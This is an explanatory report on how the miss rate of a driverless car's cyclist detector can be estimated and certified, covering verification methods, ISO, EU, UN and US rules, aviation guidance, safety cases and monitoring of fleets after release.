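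The researchers tested this method on two simple simulations. In the first, an agent had to reach a point on a plane using a noisy estimate of that point's position. In one experiment, the calculation guaranteed a success rate of only 58%, although all 1,000 simulated runs succeeded. When the researchers added a large constant error to the estimates, the success rate fell to between 3% and 51%, and the calculated confidence that the model still applied fell to zero. This fall in confidence is a useful warning, because a fixed contract would not show that its assumption had failed. In the unchanged environment, the confidence was between 65% and 78%, but these figures are medians over the tiles, and a strict guarantee requires the worst case.

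The second simulation used a camera image to locate a car that had to climb a hill. Peper and colleagues report a guarantee of 99.91% for two starting points, both close to the top with the car already moving fast. They say the main limitation is the size of the calculation. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, also note that this kind of verification scales poorly to vision systems because it requires a detailed model of perception.

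Sampling would take many more images if the error rate had to be very low. The hill simulation used 100 images in each of its 1,008 tiles. Showing an error rate below one in a million in every tile would take about 3 million images per tile, or 3 billion overall. Engineers could accept a higher rate per image if a crash required several errors in a row, but in the model, the random error at each step is independent of the previous ones. A detector that misses a half-hidden cyclist in one frame will probably miss her in the next, so the calculation could underestimate the risk of hitting her.

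### Weighting small regions by how often they occur

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, offer a way to turn local results into an overall error rate. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

error rate = sum over all cells of (share of real inputs in the cell × error rate within the cell)

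The first factor is the operational profile, divided much more finely than into day, night and rain. The software estimates it from the density of the collected data in each cell. It estimates the second factor by running the model on random inputs from the cell, though a formal proof could also supply this figure. Weighting matters because robustness in situations that never occur does not make a model more reliable.

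For inputs of two numbers, Dong and colleagues could assess all 62,500 cells. The average error rate over the cells was 0.30%, but weighting each cell by how common its inputs were raised the rate to 0.49%, because the errors were concentrated where inputs were common. The upper confidence bound was slightly higher but also rounded to 0.49%.

However, the model got 1.8% of the separate test points wrong. In two other examples, the bounds were 0.83% and 0.53%, while the test error rates were 8.0% and 0.79%. Dong and colleagues interpret the gap in the first example as a sign that the model is robust. But if the test points reflect real use, all three bounds are probably too low. One possible reason is that the method takes the model's majority answer as correct in cells that contain no data, so an empty cell where the model is consistently wrong counts as free of errors.

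The method also assumes that a small enough cell has only one right answer. Dong and colleagues point to evidence that images of different classes in common datasets are well separated. The assumption is less plausible for occlusion, because as a van gradually covers a cyclist, there is no clear gap between the images that show her and the images that don't.

The space of possible images has far too many cells to assess them all. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers to estimate how common it is, then test the model on inputs close to randomly selected images from the dataset. The estimated error rate doesn't account for situations missing from the dataset, such as a cargo bike passing a hedge at dusk if nobody has photographed one.

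## What evidence do regulators and standards accept?

The main standards and regulations for road vehicles require manufacturers to follow a sound development process, pass certain tests and argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable. None sets a maximum miss rate for a detector, and the manufacturer usually chooses any number used to define acceptable risk.

### Four standards for road vehicles

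ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard, deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken wire or a programming mistake. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) explains that engineers rate each hazard by how often the situation arises, how well a driver could control it and how severe the harm could be. They then combine the ratings into a level from A to D, with D the strictest. In a driverless car, failing to brake for a cyclist would probably rank near D, because cyclists are common, a collision can kill and nobody is at the wheel to intervene.

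At level D, the standard's target for random hardware failures is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The standard has no equivalent figure for software. Instead, the level determines how thoroughly engineers inspect the code and how much of it their tests execute. Borg and colleagues conclude that these methods do not suit neural networks. A reviewer learns little from reading millions of weights. A typical network also runs the same instructions for every image, so a single test image can execute nearly all the code.

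A detector can miss a cyclist with hidden wheels even when the computer has no fault and runs the network as its developers intended. ISO 21448 covers such failures. Guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre divides their causes into gaps in the specification, such as a scenario nobody considered, and limits of the implementation, such as a sensor that performs poorly in certain conditions. The standard requires developers to look for hazardous scenarios they don't yet know about, which is the purpose of slice discovery and stress testing. They must also set a criterion for acceptable risk and a validation target, but the standard doesn't specify values for either.

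ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI components. It adds requirements for collecting and checking data, for specifying what a model must do and for arguing that the model does it. UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies to the whole autonomous vehicle. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists the topics the argument must address but does not set pass marks for driving performance.

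### The European Union's indicative number

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, comes closest to setting a number. Manufacturers must define acceptance criteria that take account of accident data, the performance of careful and competent drivers, and the state of the art. A footnote in the EUR-Lex text gives one death per 10 million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour) as an "indicative" criterion. That is less than a fifth of the US rate that Lala starts from. Manufacturers may use another measure if they show it leads to no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

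Showing a rate below 10⁻⁷ by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. At 25 mph, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles amount to about 11 million hours. The Joint Research Centre's guidance describes three ways to support such a claim:

- Simulate many scenarios and weight the results by how often each scenario occurs.
- Run the new software on recordings of entire trips and estimate the collisions it would have had.
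- Test on real roads, but divide the criterion into smaller ones for parts of the system that fail with some degree of independence.

Each approach depends on an assumption that is hard to check at very low error rates. The assumptions are that the weights and simulated sensor errors are right, that the road users in a recording would have behaved the same way around the new software, and that separate parts fail independently. The guidance notes that the simulation results depend on an accurate and sufficiently complete description of the scenarios, and it recommends combining the statistics with qualitative arguments.

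The regulation also requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid a crossing cyclist who is in plain view and riding at up to 15 km/h. If something obstructs the view of the cyclist, the vehicle only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A car approaching at 50 km/h could therefore comply even if it hit a cyclist hidden by a parked van at 30 km/h.

Even this leaves little time for a late detection. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 0.7 seconds to slow by 20 km/h, about as long as the cyclist takes to ride from the van's edge to the car's path.

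The approval authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management, examines its documents and makes spot checks. An amendment by the European Commission (2026) requires manufacturers to extend much of that safety management to suppliers and service providers, which may include the company that trained the detector.

### The UN regulation

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions because countries belong to two different vehicle treaties. Under one version, Regulation No. 185, authorities approve vehicles before sale. This regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026). A UN official quoted in CTV News'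 *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to enter into force in January 2027.

The other version is a global technical regulation under a treaty that includes the United States. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is expected to begin incorporating such a regulation into its own rules but can decline if it gives notice of the reason.

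Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the draft's safety standard as at least the level of a competent and careful human driver. The law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft prescribes no single performance metric and emphasises the safety case. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, describes the drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The accompanying guidance was still under discussion in the spring. In one proposal that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the European Commission acknowledges that no single item can robustly document test coverage.

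### Self-certification in the United States

US manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards and don't need government approval before sale. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and seek a recall, as it has with Waymo's school-bus and construction-zone failures. No federal standard yet specifies how reliably a driverless car must detect cyclists. Some current proposals only adapt old rules to cars without drivers. For example, NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) concerns a gear-selection requirement.

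The Trump administration is also developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA plans to ask the public how to assess the vehicles' performance and expects eventually to choose tests that are objective, practicable and repeatable. A repeatable test with a dummy cyclist would set a minimum standard for detection but, like Euro NCAP's five runs, would provide little information about the miss rate.

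Two bills in Congress rely on safety cases. The SELF DRIVE Act would have manufacturers certify their own systems against a safety case and would raise the limit on vehicles a company could deploy from 2,500 to 90,000, according to Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026). A House subcommittee passed the bill 12 to 11 in February 2026. Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* reports that it requires federal safety standards by September 2027. A rival Senate bill would require manufacturers to define an operational design domain and would prohibit driving outside it.

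The second bill covers autonomous trucks. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a performance-based standard, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. Manufacturers would then use a safety case to show that their trucks are at least as safe as human-driven trucks. The safety case would have to cover detection of vulnerable road users, but FreightWaves mentions no required detection rate.

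### Aviation's request for a bound

Learned models fit aviation's strict software rules poorly. Durand, Dubois and Moss explain in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that engineers normally trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that verify it. They can't do this for a network's weights, which come from training data. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has responded with guidance that adds checks on the data and training, then a second round once the model runs on the aircraft's own computer.

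EASA also asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". A generalisation bound is a limit on how much worse a model performs on new data than on the data used to build it. In its simplest textbook form, the bound is

gap in error rate ≤ √((ln N + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ 2n)

Here n is the number of independent training images, N is the number of different models that training could have produced, and δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 32 million possible versions, so ln N is about 22 million. With 10 million training images, the formula limits the gap to 105 percentage points, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 100. Researchers have derived tighter bounds, but EASA acknowledges that theoretical bounds are usually too loose for large networks.

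A separate test set gives a much lower limit because the model is fixed before the test, so N is 1. With 10 million test images and δ at 5%, the limit falls to 0.04 percentage points. But this is ordinary statistical testing, so it still needs independent images, correct labels and a realistic mix of situations. Durand and colleagues report EASA's view that an estimated failure probability is necessary but not sufficient for certification.

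Aviation has so far kept learned models away from the most critical tasks. Christensen and colleagues found that developers had shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance only up to level C, and only for selected applications such as classifying runway signs. Level C covers functions whose failure would be "major", and is two levels below level A, which covers failures that could destroy the aircraft.

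### A published safety case for a pedestrian detector

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives developers a template for the part of a safety case that concerns a learned model. Its six stages cover the model's role in the system, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers produce evidence and an argument that connects it to a safety claim.

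Borg and other researchers applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system that detects pedestrians in a simulator, and published the complete safety case in 2022. Their requirements for the detector included these:

- It misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, it misses no pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one frame.
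- It places pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position.

The second requirement is stricter than the first. It allows a detector to miss the same pedestrian two or more times in at most 1% of five-frame sequences. A detector that missed 7% of pedestrians independently in each frame would do so in about 4% of sequences, so the researchers took account of how misses cluster. Even the 1% limit allows one sequence in 100 to fail, and each sequence lasts only half a second at ten frames a second. That rate may be tolerable in a system that assists a human driver, but would be far too high for a driverless car. The case covers only a narrow set of simulated conditions. It shows how to organise the evidence, but leaves open whether anyone could collect enough to support a much lower rate.

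### A safety case for the hidden cyclist

Suppose a company wants to run driverless cars on streets with parked vans. Its top claim is that missed cyclists will cause no more than 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per encounter, the allowance derived earlier from the human death rate. The company supports this with four narrower claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The data match the streets where the cars will drive | Records of light, weather, parked vehicles and types of bicycle; a second team's labels for a sample | Rare situations may be missing from the records |
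| The detector finds cyclists in every important slice | New test encounters for each slice, including hidden wheels, dusk and cargo bikes | Nobody may have thought of the worst slice |
| A monitor recognises conditions in which the detector is unreliable | Tests with glare, fog and a dirty lens | The monitor may fail in the same conditions as the detector |
| The car can slow down in time when the monitor warns it | Track tests and lower speeds beside parked vans | The result depends on the speed the company considers reasonable |

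Explanations and failure searches mainly support the second claim. If feature-level explanations show that the detector relies on wheels, the company can add a slice for hidden wheels and collect more training images. Stress tests and slice discovery may suggest other slices. The company then has to measure the miss rate in each slice on new data. Durand and colleagues consider explanations unnecessary for certification, because what matters is the performance of the whole system. That seems right for measuring a known slice, but a company that never looks inside its model may not know which slices to measure.

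*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) offers a possible method for the third claim. The researchers studied the object detector in a car that parks itself. They traced hazards, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden by an object, back to conditions that could contribute to them, including fog, rain, sun angle and the car's speed. While the car drives, software uses current measurements of these conditions to update the probability that the detector is working correctly, along with the uncertainty in that estimate. The car could slow down when confidence in the detector falls. The researchers developed the method partly because an earlier safety case for the same parking system had no quantitative measure of confidence in its claims.

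### Can a safety case hide an unsupported number?

Supporters of safety cases argue that no single test can show a very low rate of harm, so companies need a way to combine several kinds of evidence. A safety case also states its assumptions, so a reviewer can challenge each one. Marc Scribner, a transport analyst at the Reason Foundation, considers fixed performance standards a poor fit for driverless vehicles, and says in Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) that there is no agreement yet on an appropriate standard or how to test it.

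Critics worry that a long argument can make a weak number look well supported. The cyclist example shows how this could happen. On the strict assumptions from earlier, one miss in 20 kills, and the detector may miss no more than one cyclist in 9 million. The company now adds two plausible figures:

| Assumption | Allowed miss rate | Encounters needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| One miss in 20 kills | 1 in 9 million | 27 million |
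| Lower speeds beside vans reduce this to one in 500 | 1 in 364,000 | 1.1 million |
| The monitor also prevents nine in ten of the remaining deaths | 1 in 36,000 | 109,000 |

The required test is now about 250 times shorter, and the last step depends entirely on the monitor. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor works for at least nine in ten misses, the company needs about 29 misses, and the monitor must respond successfully to all of them. A detector that misses one cyclist in 36,000 takes about a million encounters to produce that many, so the company would need about as much data as it would without the monitor. It could create misses deliberately, but it would then have to show that the monitor works equally well on natural ones.

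The company might instead write that experts judged the monitor 90% effective. If the true figure were 50%, missed cyclists would cause five times as many deaths as the company claimed.

Real safety cases have had such problems. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise, prepared by people who assumed it was safe. A manufacturer that wants to sell its cars also has a reason to favour a reassuring conclusion. The EU rules let the manufacturer keep confidential material on its own premises, where the authority can inspect it but outside researchers cannot.

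The two sides disagree more about what a reviewer should accept when some evidence is missing than about the value of combining evidence. A reviewer could require a source and a confidence level for every number the top claim depends on. In the example, this would show that the monitor's 90% is a guess. The company would then have to collect more data, drive more slowly or make a weaker claim.

In feedback on the draft EU regulation, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argued that automated driving should improve road safety rather than just maintain it. ETSC wanted the minimum level to cover serious injuries as well as deaths and to become stricter over time. Including injuries in the top claim would also make it easier to test.

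### Monitoring after release

If nobody can show a very low death rate in advance, a regulator can approve a limited fleet, monitor it and withdraw approval if the early results are bad. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to report on their vehicles in service, and the UN rules require continuous monitoring. A manufacturer that departs from the EU's standard scenario parameters must also support its own assumptions with data from the road.

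The rule for withdrawal has to balance two errors. At the EU's indicative rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars that drives 5 million hours a year would cause an average of one death every two years. A fleet ten times as dangerous would cause an average of five a year.

| Withdraw approval after | Chance of withdrawing within a year if the fleet just meets the criterion | Chance if it is ten times as dangerous |
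|---|---|---|
| One death | 39% | 99% |
| Two deaths | 9% | 96% |
| Three deaths | 1.4% | 88% |

Waiting for three deaths before withdrawing approval makes an acceptable fleet less likely to lose it by chance, but a dangerous fleet will have killed three people by then. The rule is also poor at detecting smaller problems. A fleet twice as dangerous as the criterion allows would have only an 8% chance of losing its approval in the first year. Starting with fewer cars limits the harm, which is the idea behind bootstrapping confidence, but evidence then accumulates more slowly.

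Regulators can act sooner if they count less serious, more common events. UL 4600 calls for companies to track safety performance indicators, which measure whether an assumption in the safety case still holds. One indicator could be how often the car first detects a cyclist too late to stop gently. At ten per hour of driving, the fleet would have 50 million encounters with cyclists a year. If its detector missed one cyclist in 100,000 instead of one in 9 million, it would miss more than one a day. Finding those misses would again require roadside cameras or a manual review of recordings.

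Regulators also have to decide which results justify action. The engineering association SAE proposed treating a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that conclusion, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This would avoid withdrawing a fleet over a harmless fault, but the cars would keep driving during the analysis, which could take time. Before anyone was hurt, California barred Waymo from freeways because of its failures in construction zones. Because a software fault can affect every car at once, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

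Outsiders need mileage as well as crash reports to check the results. According to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026), a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would create a national database of crash reports and quarterly mileage. NHTSA's crash-reporting programme is still the main national source. In 2026 NHTSA sought to extend it for three years with lighter reporting requirements.
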